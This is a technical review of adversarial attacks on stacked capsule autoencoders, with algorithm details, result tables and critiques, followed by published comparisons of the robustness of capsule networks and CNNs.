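The simplest of the three algorithms, gradient direction update, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers $f$. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats:

$$x_{N+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x_N-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_N} f(x_N)\big)\Big),\qquad x_0=x .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and clipping sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Dai and Xiong used $\eta = 0.05$ and 100 steps.

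GDU adapts the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). GDU subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it, because it lowers presences where the basic iterative method raises a loss. It also removes the limit $\varepsilon$ on how much each pixel can change. At 0.05 per step, a pixel can go from black to white in 20 steps, so the size of the perturbation depends on how the attack runs rather than on a preset limit.

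The algorithm limits the size of the perturbation only by choosing which one to return. It runs for 100 steps, classifying the image after each one, and returns the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm among those that changed the label. This is usually one of the first to change the label, because the image tends to drift away from the original as the steps accumulate.

Because the method uses only the sign of the gradient, it still works when the gradient is very small, as it often is for presences close to 1. However, it wastes distortion by changing pixels that barely affect $f$ as much as pixels that affect it strongly. Suppose that $f$ has a slope of 0.30 with respect to one pixel and 0.01 with respect to another. A sign step of 0.05 on each lowers $f$ by about 0.0155. A step of the same L2 length directly against the gradient would put nearly all the change into the first pixel and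 lower $f$ by about 0.0212.

### Pixel saliency to capsules (PSC)

PSC changes only two pixels at a time. It adapts the saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). That attack looks for the pair of pixels that, when brightened, most effectively raises the score of a target class while lowering those of the others. PSC replaces the target class with the active set and darkens pixels instead of brightening them.

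For each pair of pixels $u$ and $v$, PSC calculates two sums of slopes:

$$A_{uv}=\sum_{i\in\{u,v\}}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_{j\in S}E(x)_j,\qquad R_{uv}=\sum_{i\in\{u,v\}}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_{j\notin S}E(x)_j .$$

$A_{uv}$ measures how the total presence of the capsules in $S$ changes when both pixels become brighter, and $R_{uv}$ measures the same for the capsules outside $S$. Darkening a pair with $A_{uv}>0$ and $R_{uv}<0$ should lower the presence of the active capsules and raise that of the others. Among these pairs, PSC picks the one with the largest product $-A_{uv}R_{uv}$.

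Pairs give the algorithm more choice than single pixels. For example, one pixel might have a slope of +0.30 for the capsules inside $S$ and +0.02 for those outside, while a second has slopes of +0.10 and −0.08. The first pixel would not qualify on its own, because darkening it would slightly lower the capsules outside $S$ as well. Together the pixels have slopes of +0.40 and −0.06, so the pair qualifies. A digit with 150 non-black pixels has 11,175 pairs to compare, but once the algorithm has the gradients for single pixels, each comparison takes only a few additions and a multiplication.

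The algorithm keeps a list of all pixels with values above 0. In each round it does the following:

1. It asks the classifier for the current label and stops if the label has changed. It also stops if the list is empty, in which case the attack has failed.
2. It computes the gradients at the current image and picks the best pair from the list.
3. It lowers both pixels by 0.5, but not below 0, and removes any pixel that has reached 0 from the list.

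Dai and Xiong allowed up to 200 rounds. With a step of 0.5, two rounds can turn a white pixel black. The slopes describe only small changes and predict the effect of such a large step poorly, so PSC has to recompute them every round. The published pseudocode does not specify what happens when no pair in the list qualifies.

PSC only darkens pixels, so it can erase parts of a white digit but cannot draw new strokes. Papernot and colleagues could start from a black image and brighten pixels until the network classified it as any digit they chose. PSC could not change a black image, because its list of pixels to darken would be empty.

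PSC is also the only one of the three algorithms that accounts for the capsules outside $S$. In the invented example, halving the first two presences left the image in A. If the attack had also raised the third presence above 0.5, the label would have changed to B. However, $R_{uv}$ adds up all the capsules outside $S$ without singling out any class, so PSC might raise the fourth and fifth capsules instead, which would not help move this image from A to B.

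### The optimiser version (OPT)

GDU and PSC never include the size of the perturbation in the quantity they minimise. OPT does, following the form of the Carlini-Wagner attack:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2+\alpha\, f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The weight $\alpha$ plays the same role as $c$ in that attack, and it needs to be large when presences are near 1. Close to the clean image, moving any distance adds that distance to the first term, so the move lowers the objective only if $\alpha$ times the slope of $f$ is greater than 1. If the slope is 0.01, $\alpha$ has to exceed 100.

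Carlini and Wagner found the same problem with losses based on a network's final probabilities, which also flatten out near 0 and 1. One such loss needed a weight of about a million on average. Once the image had moved away from its starting point, the slope rose steeply and that weight became far too large, so the search distorted the image more than necessary. They therefore preferred a loss based on logits. The presences that OPT minimises also come from saturating functions, so OPT may have a milder form of this problem.

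**Keeping pixels valid.** GDU clips pixels after each step, but this can disrupt an optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it. Clipping inside the loss has a different drawback. Once a pixel has passed the limit, its gradient is zero, and the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back. OPT uses Carlini and Wagner's change of variables instead. It optimises a new variable $\delta'$, which can take any value, and converts it into a valid image:

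$$w=\operatorname{arctanh}(2x-1),\qquad x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w+\delta')+1\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The same change in $\delta'$ has less effect on very dark or very bright pixels than on grey ones. Adding 0.2 to $\delta'$ moves a pixel from 0.50 to 0.60, but from 0.95 only to about 0.97.

A completely black pixel would have $w=-\infty$, so Dai and Xiong multiply $2x-1$ by a constant before applying arctanh. With a constant of 0.999, a black pixel would start at $w=-3.8$, and adding 1 to $w$ would raise its brightness only from 0.0005 to 0.004. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, which may be why OPT needs large steps. Dai and Xiong use Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, with a learning rate of 1.0. The first version of the attack used the optimiser RMSProp with a rate of 0.1.

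In the inner loop, OPT keeps $\alpha$ fixed, starts from random values of $\delta'$ between 0 and 1, and takes 300 optimiser steps. After every step, it converts $\delta'$ into an image and runs the classifier on it. If the label has changed and the perturbation is smaller than any earlier successful one, OPT saves the perturbation.

The algorithm has to save intermediate results because the value of $f$ doesn't show whether the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner's function drops to zero when the label changes, after which only the distance term matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original. But $f$ keeps falling after the label has changed. In the invented example, $f$ is 0.50 when the image is already in B, and the optimiser can still reduce it by pushing the two presences towards zero. With a large $\alpha$, the search runs past the cluster boundary and adds distortion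 that the attack doesn't need.

To limit this overshoot, OPT's outer loop searches for the smallest weight $\alpha$ that still changes the label. It starts with $\alpha=100$, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of infinity. In each round, $\alpha$ becomes the new upper bound if the inner loop finds a successful perturbation, and the new lower bound if it doesn't. The next $\alpha$ is the midpoint of the two bounds, or ten times the current value if the upper bound is still infinite. For example, if 100 and 50 succeed and 25 fails, the next value is 37.5. After nine rounds, OPT returns the smallest successful perturbation found in any of them.

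Carlini and Wagner tested this kind of search with their own loss. The smallest successful weight gave a distortion within 5% of the best they could find for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. They also searched for much longer, trying 20 weights with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, compared with 2,700 for OPT. A longer search might therefore find smaller perturbations than Dai and Xiong measured.

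Dai and Xiong's algorithms treat brightness as continuous, but a stored image normally has 256 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner rounded every attacked image to the nearest valid level before counting it as a success, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation. Dai and Xiong's algorithms don't include this step.

OPT takes more computation than GDU and PSC but finds smaller perturbations, as tests on three image datasets confirm. GDU takes 100 steps per image and PSC at most 200, and Dai and Xiong describe PSC as the fastest of the three because it stops at the first success. When they later needed many attacked images for training, they made OPT faster by replacing Adam with signed gradient steps on $\delta'$ and cutting the total number of steps from 2,700 to 150.

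### Keeping the changes near the object

In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the background is completely black, so even faint noise there is easy to see. Dai and Xiong therefore restrict the attack with a mask. The mask value of a pixel is the average brightness of the 3 × 3 block around it:

$$m_i=\frac19\Big(x_i+\sum_{j\in N_8(i)}x_j\Big),$$

where $N_8(i)$ is the set of the pixel's eight neighbours. In the middle of a thick white stroke the mask is 1. For a black pixel beside a straight vertical edge, three of the nine pixels are white and the mask is 0.33. Where the whole block is black, the mask is 0 and the pixel can't change.

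Each algorithm applies the mask to a different quantity. GDU multiplies each pixel's step by its mask value, so a pixel beside the edge moves by about 0.017 per step instead of 0.05. OPT multiplies the perturbation by the mask. PSC multiplies the saliencies by the mask, which makes pixels in dark surroundings less likely to be chosen. The mask matters least for PSC, because PSC never changes black pixels even without it.

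The mask restricts the attacker, so a successful attack with it is stronger evidence of weakness than one without it. It also prevents isolated marks far from the object, though people may still notice a large change within a stroke. In the first version, Dai and Xiong related the mask to the information content of each region, but its values depend only on brightness, so a uniformly white area gets the highest value despite containing little information.

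### When suppression can fail

The suppression objective is a proxy for changing the label, so its value can fall while the label stays the same. This is most likely when the presences are dense, when classes share capsules, or when the cluster boundary is too far away for the perturbation to cross.

Suppose first that an image has the presences (0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40). The average is 0.50, so $S$ contains the first two capsules, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.50 is unimportant. In a model with presences like these, the class might depend on small differences across all five capsules, and lowering two of them would not necessarily move the image towards another cluster. The SCAE tends to produce such dense presences when trained without its sparsity losses.

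The noise that Kosiorek and colleagues add during training also makes the presences nearly binary, but the attack may not depend on it. Dai and Xiong set the noise to zero in the model they trained on German traffic signs, and their attack still succeeded on nearly all images. The sparsity losses alone may make the presences sparse enough. Kosiorek and colleagues found the noise in the object capsules unnecessary for accuracy and suggested that the sparsity losses might be the reason.

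A capsule that is active for both 4s and 9s causes a different problem. Its typical presence is similar in both clusters, so its weight in the choice between them is close to zero. It still belongs to the active set of every 4, so the attacker adds distortion to lower its presence without moving the image closer to the 9s. In the extreme case, which the sparsity losses are also meant to prevent, the same few capsules are active for every image. $S$ is then the same for all classes and gives no information about what distinguishes them.

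Suppression can fail even when the presences are perfectly sparse, if the boundary is too far away. Take an image from cluster B in the invented example, with the presences (0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Its active set contains only the third capsule. If the attacker lowers that presence to zero, the left-hand side of the rule is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.09, well below the 0.45 needed for A, so the image stays in B however far $f$ falls. Suppression can move an image from A to B but not from B to A, because B's centre is closer to the origin.

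In a real SCAE, this obstacle is less strict. All object capsules depend on the same parts, so a perturbation that lowers some presences usually changes others too, and the presence of a capsule outside $S$ may rise enough to move the image across the boundary. GDU and OPT are not designed to produce this effect, but they keep any perturbation that changes the label. An attacker could target the effect directly by minimising the distance to another cluster centre, but would also need to know the classifier's cluster centres.

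## Results of the attack on three image datasets

Dai and Xiong trained an SCAE on each of three datasets and tested their three algorithms on these models. OPT changed the label of every image, and GDU and PSC did so for nearly all of them.

### Models and test images

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have ten classes each. The third dataset, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. The SCAE performed poorly on the full set of 43, so Dai and Xiong kept only ten. They also rescaled each photograph so that its darkest value became 0 and its brightest 1, which reduces differences in lighting. The traffic-sign model was larger than the other two, with 40 part capsules and 64 object capsules instead of 24 of each.

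| Clean accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on prior presences | 97.8% | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| k-means on posterior presences | 97.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |

Only the MNIST model is a good classifier. Dai and Xiong excluded SVHN because the SCAE's published accuracy of 55.3% was too low, yet their posterior classifier for traffic signs was less than one percentage point more accurate.

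Each test used 5,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The attack success rate is the share of these images that the classifier mislabelled afterwards, so its ordinary errors do not count as successes.

### Success rates and perturbation sizes

Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the mean L2 norm of the perturbations.

| Dataset and classifier | GDU | PSC | OPT |
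|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, prior | 97.9%, 2.63 | 100%, 3.80 | 100%, 1.08 |
| MNIST, posterior | 89.9%, 3.10 | 99.9%, 4.50 | 100%, 1.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST, prior | 98.4%, 3.05 | 99.6%, 4.09 | 100%, 1.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, posterior | 96.9%, 3.08 | 96.2%, 4.02 | 100%, 1.36 |
| GTSRB, prior | 100%, 2.19 | 97.8%, 3.74 | 100%, 0.96 |
| GTSRB, posterior | 100%, 2.70 | 97.9%, 4.31 | 100%, 0.83 |

All 30,000 OPT attacks succeeded. GDU's perturbations were 2.2 to 3.3 times as large as OPT's, and PSC's were 2.9 to 5.2 times as large. Dai and Xiong report an average success rate of 98.6%, which is the unweighted mean of the eighteen rates in the table.

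The lowest success rate was 89.9%, on MNIST, where GDU failed on 503 of 5,000 images. OPT succeeded on all 5,000 in the same setting, so GDU probably failed because its search is crude, not because the model resisted the attack. The mask may also have contributed to the failures, since GDU never failed on the traffic signs, which have no black background to protect.

GDU's reported mean norms may be too low. The published pseudocode returns a zero perturbation when a run fails, and Dai and Xiong do not say whether they excluded failed runs from the averages. If they included those runs, the successful perturbations in the setting with an 89.9% success rate had a mean norm of 3.45, not the reported 3.10.

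Perturbation sizes also vary considerably between images. For OPT on Fashion-MNIST with the posterior classifier, the standard deviation is 0.99 around a mean of 1.36. Norms cannot be negative, so a spread this wide suggests that a minority of images needed much larger changes than the average. The sizes were more uniform for the traffic signs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around a mean of 0.96 for the prior classifier.

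### What a norm of 1.08 means for the pixels

To turn an L2 norm into a change per pixel, one needs the size of the input. MNIST digits are 28 × 28 pixels, but Dai and Xiong list a canvas size of 40 for all three models. Kosiorek and colleagues used a 40 × 40 version of MNIST in which the digit sits on a larger black canvas, shifted by up to six pixels in each direction. With that format, the input has 1,600 pixels, and the root-mean-square change per pixel is

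$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt n}=\frac{1.08}{\sqrt{1600}}\approx 0.027 .$$

This is about 7 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. On the original 784 pixels, the same norm would give 0.039, or about 10 steps. A 40 × 40 colour photograph has 4,800 values, so the mean norm of 0.96 for traffic signs gives 0.014, or between 3 and 4 steps.

For MNIST, this average is misleading because most of the 1,600 pixels are background that the mask keeps black. If a digit and its surroundings cover 250 pixels, a norm of 1.08 spread evenly over them changes each pixel by 0.068, or about 17 steps. The attack may also change some pixels more than others, but Dai and Xiong do not report the L-infinity norm, which would show the largest change to any single pixel.

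### A second experiment with a limit on size

In the first experiment, the perturbation could be any size. Such an attack can in principle erase the object, so its success rate means little unless the perturbation norms are also reported. In their later work on defences, Dai and Xiong trained new SCAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with OPT, limiting the perturbation's L2 norm to 4 for MNIST and 5 for Fashion-MNIST.

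On MNIST, the accuracy of the undefended model fell from 97.4% to 0.4% with the prior classifier and from 97.6% to 0.8% with the posterior one. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 67.7% to 3.8% and from 66.8% to 1.9%, respectively. The attack therefore works on more than one set of trained weights.

Dai and Xiong chose these 5,000 images at random, without first removing those that the model misclassified. This makes the Fashion-MNIST figures harder to interpret, because the attack can accidentally correct a wrong label. Some of the remaining 3.8% may be images whose labels it corrected.

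They also write that the limits ensure the perturbations are imperceptible, which is hard to accept for MNIST. A perturbation with a norm of 4 can turn 16 pixels from black to white, or change each of 250 pixels by a quarter of the full brightness range. Most of OPT's perturbations in the first experiment were much smaller than this, so the claim is more plausible for a typical attacked image than for one at the limit.

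### Missing comparisons

Dai and Xiong did not attack a CNN, so their results cannot show whether the SCAE is easier or harder to fool than a conventional network. A fair comparison would use the same images, mask and search on both networks. Perturbation norms from other studies are a poor substitute because input sizes and masks differ.

The researchers also ran no random-noise control. They describe the SCAE as less vulnerable to random perturbations because it takes the spatial relations between features into account, but did not test this claim. Adding random noise with the same mask and a norm of 1.08 would show how much of the attack's effect depends on the direction of the perturbation. Noise would probably do little on MNIST, since the clusters of presence vectors lie far apart. Its effect on the other two datasets is harder to predict, because a model that misclassifies about 40%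 of clean images presumably has overlapping clusters, and many of the images it labels correctly may lie close to a boundary.

Lower clean accuracy did not always mean that a smaller perturbation was enough. Fashion-MNIST needed larger perturbations than MNIST, although clean accuracy was much lower on Fashion-MNIST. Clothing fills more of the picture than a digit does, so the mask leaves the attacker more pixels to change. The two datasets differ in too many ways to rank the models by perturbation norm.

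Dai and Xiong ran only white-box tests. They did not test whether perturbations made for one SCAE work on another model, or whether an attack can succeed using only queries. The results apply to an attacker who has the model's weights, or who has good reason to think that attacks on a substitute model will transfer.

The traffic sign results suggest a practical danger, but every attack was carried out on image files, and none was tested on a photograph of a printed sign. In the journal version of their paper, Dai and Xiong acknowledge that rotating or resizing an attacked image makes the attack less effective, though they give no figures. This weakness matters most for traffic sign recognition, because a camera in a moving car sees a sign at changing sizes and angles. An attacker might overcome it by optimising one perturbation over many sizes and angles at once. Dai and Xiong left the problem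 to future work.

### Whether the image keeps its structure

Dai and Xiong conclude that their attack changes "neither the image structure nor the original pose of the existing parts" but alters the SCAE's encoding. As evidence, they show one randomly chosen image per dataset, attacked with each algorithm. They did not have people judge the images and did not report the part poses before and after the attack.

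If structure means what a person sees, the claim is plausible for OPT but doubtful for PSC. PSC only darkens pixels, and its mean norm of 4.50 on MNIST is equivalent to turning about 20 fully white pixels black. Blackening nine pixels is enough to cut a gap three pixels long in a stroke three pixels wide. Some of PSC's successes may therefore be images with a visibly broken stroke, and a person might read a few of them differently too.

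The SCAE computes the object presences, and therefore the label, only from its description of the parts it finds. If "structure" means those parts, the attack must have changed something in their description. The poses could have stayed almost the same while the attributes changed, but Dai and Xiong did not measure either.

The experiment shows only that a small change to the pixels, which can leave the visible parts in place, is enough to change the object presences and the label. That counts against the hope that a classifier built on parts and wholes would change its label only when a person would.

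### Part encoder or part-whole reasoning

The failure could begin in either stage. Write $J_{\text{part}}$ for the matrix of slopes that relates the pixels to the part descriptions, and $J_{\text{object}}$ for the matrix that relates the part descriptions to the object presences. For a small perturbation, the change in the presences is roughly

$$\Delta E\approx J_{\text{object}}\,J_{\text{part}}\,\delta .$$

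A large $\Delta E$ can arise because the part CNN turns a faint change in the pixels into a large error in the parts, or because the Set Transformer is highly sensitive to slight errors in the parts. Only the first would leave the case for part-whole reasoning intact, since an object stage can hardly be expected to find the right object from the wrong parts. Dai and Xiong measured only the final result, which depends on the product of the two matrices.

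Dai and Xiong copied the capsule files from Kosiorek's public repository, whose training code contains a gradient block. Neither version of the attack paper mentions removing it. If the block remained in place, a search with full gradients might need even smaller perturbations.

Swapping part descriptions between clean and attacked images could separate the effects of the part and object stages. An experimenter could run the attacked image through the part CNN, replace the poses with those from the clean image, and check whether the original label returned, then do the same for the presences and the attributes. A second experiment could attack the part descriptions directly, with a limit on how far each part may move. If tiny shifts in the parts changed the label, the object stage would itself be fragile.

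Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, made a similar separation for clean images. They generated images of characters made of lines, so that the true parts were known, and compared the routing CapsNet of Sabour and colleagues with a modern CNN. Trained on pixels, the CapsNet needed many more examples than the CNN to reach the same accuracy. When both received part information from a separately trained network, they did about equally well, so the CapsNet's bottleneck was in finding the parts.

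Levi and van der Wilk also tested a Set Transformer, the type of network in the SCAE's object stage, on inferring characters from known lines. With two or more layers, its error was less than a tenth that of any other model they tried. This gives some reason to suspect the SCAE's part stage first, but the evidence is indirect because they did not test the SCAE or any attack. A network that is accurate on correct parts may still fail when an attacker shifts them slightly.

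The object stage is also open to doubt. In *Inference for Generative Capsule Models*, Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams (2021) called the encoder in the SCAE's point-set version an "opaque network" that cannot use prior knowledge of the objects' geometry. A person looking at overlapping shapes may reason that if one point is the corner of a square, a neighbouring point must belong to something else. Nazabal and colleagues thought it rather optimistic to expect a single forward pass to do the same. If they are right, the object stage may rely on learned shortcuts that an attacker can exploit even when the parts are nearly correct.

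### Replications and later work

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a new attack on the SCAE. The experiment with limited norms comes closest, but Dai and Xiong ran it themselves and used the same attack. A replication would not be hard to start, because their code is public and has a separate script for each algorithm.

Later attack tests used other capsule designs. *OrthCaps* (2024), using PGD, and *MSPCaps* (2025), using FGSM and BIM, both test capsule networks with new forms of routing on CIFAR-10. Work on the SCAE's successors, such as Sabour's FlowCapsules and the model by Nazabal and colleagues, has focused on finding parts and objects more accurately. It is still an open question whether a better stage for finding parts or a more explicit search for objects would make the attack harder.

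## Standard attacks on capsule networks and CNNs compared

Dai and Xiong attacked only the SCAE, so the evidence on whether capsules are harder to fool than CNNs comes from other studies, mostly of CapsNets with routing. Capsules did better in the early tests, but most of those tests used simple attacks. In a 2019 comparison with stronger attacks and equally accurate networks, neither type was consistently harder to fool.

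### Early tests in favour of capsules

Hinton and colleagues used FGSM at a range of strengths to attack their EM-routing network and a CNN on smallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys in five classes. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the CNN's accuracy fell well below 20%, the level of random guessing. The capsule network's accuracy fell more slowly and never dropped below 20% under untargeted FGSM. The capsule network also did much better than the CNN against targeted FGSM and against BIM.

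The capsule network was more accurate on clean images, with a test error of 1.8% against 5.2% for the CNN. Hinton and colleagues did not match the two networks' accuracy for the attacks, as they did in a separate experiment on unfamiliar viewpoints, where they stopped training the capsule network early so that both networks were equally accurate on familiar viewpoints. However, the gap of 3.4 percentage points on clean images is too small to explain the difference under attack.

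The capsule network's accuracy floor of 20% is harder to interpret. If the gradients are a good guide, an untargeted attack pushes images into wrong classes and accuracy falls towards zero, as the CNN's did. A perturbation that only ruins the image reduces accuracy to chance, which is one in five here. The capsule network's accuracy may therefore have stopped at 20% because FGSM found poor directions, although better ones existed.

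Hinton and colleagues considered whether the capsule network only appeared robust because its gradients were too small for the computer to calculate reliably, as earlier work had found with another model. The capsule network's gradients contained fewer zeros than the CNN's and were smaller by only two orders of magnitude, compared with sixteen in the earlier case, so numerical failure is an unlikely explanation. These results do not exclude gradient obfuscation, in which gradients can be calculated reliably but point the attacker in the wrong direction. This concern is also relevant to the vote-based attack in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021).

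Their black-box test does not use the capsule network's gradients. They made adversarial images on one CNN and tested them on the capsule network and a second CNN. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second CNN. Its advantage thus appeared only when the attacker used the capsule network's gradients, as one would expect if those gradients were a poor guide to constructing attacks. However, transferred images are a weak attack on any network, so this test alone cannot establish that explanation.

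Another test of EM routing gave a less favourable result. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) reports FGSM results for three routing algorithms, without a CNN for comparison. On smallNORB, the accuracy of EM routing was 28.4% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 15.3% at 0.3 and 14.4% at 0.5, so it did fall below chance. The values of $\varepsilon$ in the two studies may not be equivalent, because Hinton and colleagues normalised each image to zero mean and unit variance, and the 2018 study may have scaled the pixels differently.

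In the same experiments, accuracy varied widely with the routing algorithm. On MNIST with $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, it was 26.6% with dynamic routing, 46.6% with EM routing and 94.4% with SDA, the paper's own algorithm. A result for one capsule network is therefore weak evidence about capsule networks in general.

FGSM can become less effective as its perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of EM routing under FGSM rose from 2.0% to 5.3% and then 7.2% as $\varepsilon$ grew from 0.1 to 0.5. A larger limit should never help the defender, because an attacker with a limit of 0.5 could still use a perturbation of 0.1. It helped here because FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, even when a smaller step would work better. PGD was more successful than FGSM on these networks.

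### Robustness without agreement

*Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019) compared networks that differed less. It replaced only the last two layers of ResNet-20, a standard CNN, with capsule layers and kept the 19 convolutional layers before them. One baseline was the original ResNet-20. Another replaced the final pooling with an additional convolutional layer, to check whether extra parameters alone could explain any gain.

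Besides dynamic and EM routing, they tested a new method in which capsules do not have to agree. In self-routing, each lower capsule $i$ has a small routing network of its own, with weights $W_i^{\text{route}}$, which looks only at that capsule's pose $u_i$:

$$c_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_i^{\text{route}}u_i\big)_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\,a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower capsule and $a_j$ is that of the higher one. Suppose two lower capsules have activations of 0.9 and 0.3 and send fractions 0.8 and 0.2 of them to the same higher capsule. The higher capsule's activation is (0.72 + 0.06)/1.2 = 0.65, whether or not the two lower capsules predict the same pose for the object.

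On clean CIFAR-10 images, the original ResNet-20 had an error rate of 7.9%, the self-routing networks 7.9% to 8.2%, and the EM-routing networks 10.3% to 12.5%. Hahn and colleagues then ran targeted and untargeted white-box FGSM attacks. They found that a single routing layer could make the network significantly more robust than the CNNs, and self-routing was more robust than dynamic or EM routing.

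This supports capsules but undermines the idea that they resist attack because many pose predictions must agree, since self-routing drops that requirement and did better. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the capsules work like an ensemble, in which each makes a weak prediction with its own parameters and averaging partly cancels the errors. They also argue that clustering the votes can fail when many of them are noisy, because the algorithms assume clusters of a particular shape.

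*Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (2020) followed this set-up and added the Carlini-Wagner attack, with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.05. CapsNets with dynamic, EM and self-routing were generally harder to fool than the CNNs. At a limit of 0.05, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the CNNs on every image they had classified correctly.

This is better evidence than FGSM alone, but the attacks ran with the default settings of a software toolbox. Using the same settings for every model doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because a fixed number of steps can be enough for one network and too few for another with flatter or more curved outputs. A test of robustness should give the attacker enough steps that adding more no longer strengthens the attack.

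### A matched comparison with four attacks

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) trained a CNN and a CapsNet on each of four datasets and chose the networks so that their clean accuracies nearly matched.

| Clean accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.39% | 92.90% | 92.57% | 88.22% |
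| CapsNet | 99.40% | 92.65% | 92.35% | 88.21% |

They then ran four attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation:

- **Carlini-Wagner** is a targeted white-box attack. Michels and colleagues chose a random wrong class for each of 500 images.
- **The boundary attack** is a black-box attack that uses only the model's decisions. It starts from a heavily perturbed image that the network misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, moving closer to the original image. They ran it on 1,000 images.
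- **DeepFool** is an untargeted white-box attack. It approximates the network by a linear function, calculates the shortest way to the nearest class boundary, moves there and repeats the calculation. They ran this on 1,000 images too.
- **The universal attack** looks for a single perturbation that works on many images. It computes FGSM perturbations for a batch of images, adds their average to the running perturbation, and stops when accuracy falls below 50%.

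The usual Carlini-Wagner loss uses logits, which a CapsNet does not have, so Michels and colleagues rescaled each capsule length $F$ to $\operatorname{arctanh}(2F-1)$. This turns 0.90 into 1.10 and 0.99 into 2.30, so a small difference in length near 1 becomes a large difference in the loss.

Carlini-Wagner, the boundary attack and DeepFool ran until they fooled the network, so their success rate is uninformative. The mean L2 norm of the perturbations measures robustness instead, and a larger norm means that the attack had to change the image more. Each cell gives the norm for the CNN, then for the CapsNet.

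| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40, 1.82 | 3.07, 3.26 | 1.07, 2.02 | 6.71, 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.24, 0.93 | 0.31, 0.55 | 2.61, 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67, 0.60 | 2.42, 1.88 | 0.41, 0.80 | 2.46, 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37, 0.23 | 1.38, 0.72 | 0.23, 0.16 | 2.45, 2.70 |

The attacks needed a larger perturbation to fool the CapsNet in nine of the sixteen comparisons and to fool the CNN in seven. On MNIST, every attack needed a larger perturbation for the CapsNet. On CIFAR-10, only the universal attack did, and the Carlini-Wagner perturbation for the CapsNet was only 62% as large as for the CNN. Michels and colleagues concluded that it is hard to say which kind of network is more prone to attack.

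Neither the CapsNets nor the CNNs were safe in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a norm of 0.23 is a root-mean-square change of about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and a norm of 0.37 is less than two steps. People could not see the changes that the Carlini-Wagner, boundary and DeepFool attacks made to images for the CapsNets, but they could see the universal perturbations.

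### Why the ranking changes

Each norm in the table is an upper limit on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. An attack that searches badly on one kind of network returns unnecessarily large perturbations, which makes that network look more robust than it is.

DeepFool seems to have overlooked closer adversarial examples on the CapsNets. DeepFool was untargeted, while Carlini-Wagner was targeted. An image that reaches one particular wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so the smallest untargeted perturbation can never be larger than the smallest targeted one. DeepFool's norms on the CNNs fit this pattern, at 61% to 76% of Carlini-Wagner's, but its norms on the CapsNets were larger than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The attacks ran on different random samples of images, but larger norms on three datasets are still strong evidence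 that DeepFool missed smaller perturbations.

The likely reason is the shape of a CapsNet's output. DeepFool assumes that the slope at the current image stays constant all the way to the decision boundary. When a capsule's length is close to 1, its slope is small, so the linear approximation places the boundary too far away. Routing adds curvature because changing the pixels also changes the coupling weights. Michels and colleagues had to limit DeepFool's step size to get better results. They describe DeepFool as working on the network's probability-like outputs, without the rescaling they used for Carlini-Wagner.

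If a good untargeted attack on the CapsNets improved on Carlini-Wagner by the same proportion as DeepFool did on the CNNs, the CapsNet norms would be about 1.39 on MNIST, 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.37 on SVHN, against 1.07, 0.31 and 0.41 for the CNNs. The CapsNet would keep its lead on MNIST but lose it on the other two datasets. Nobody has shown that the same proportion applies to CapsNets, so these figures only illustrate that the DeepFool results need not reflect real robustness.

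Similar doubts apply to the universal attack because it builds on FGSM. The boundary attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot protect a network from it. Under this attack, the CapsNet's lead on MNIST shrank to 6%, and on the other three datasets it took smaller perturbations to fool the CapsNet than the CNN. This fits the black-box result of Hinton and colleagues. But the boundary attack's perturbations had norms roughly two to four times those of Carlini-Wagner, so it was also far from finding the smallest ones.

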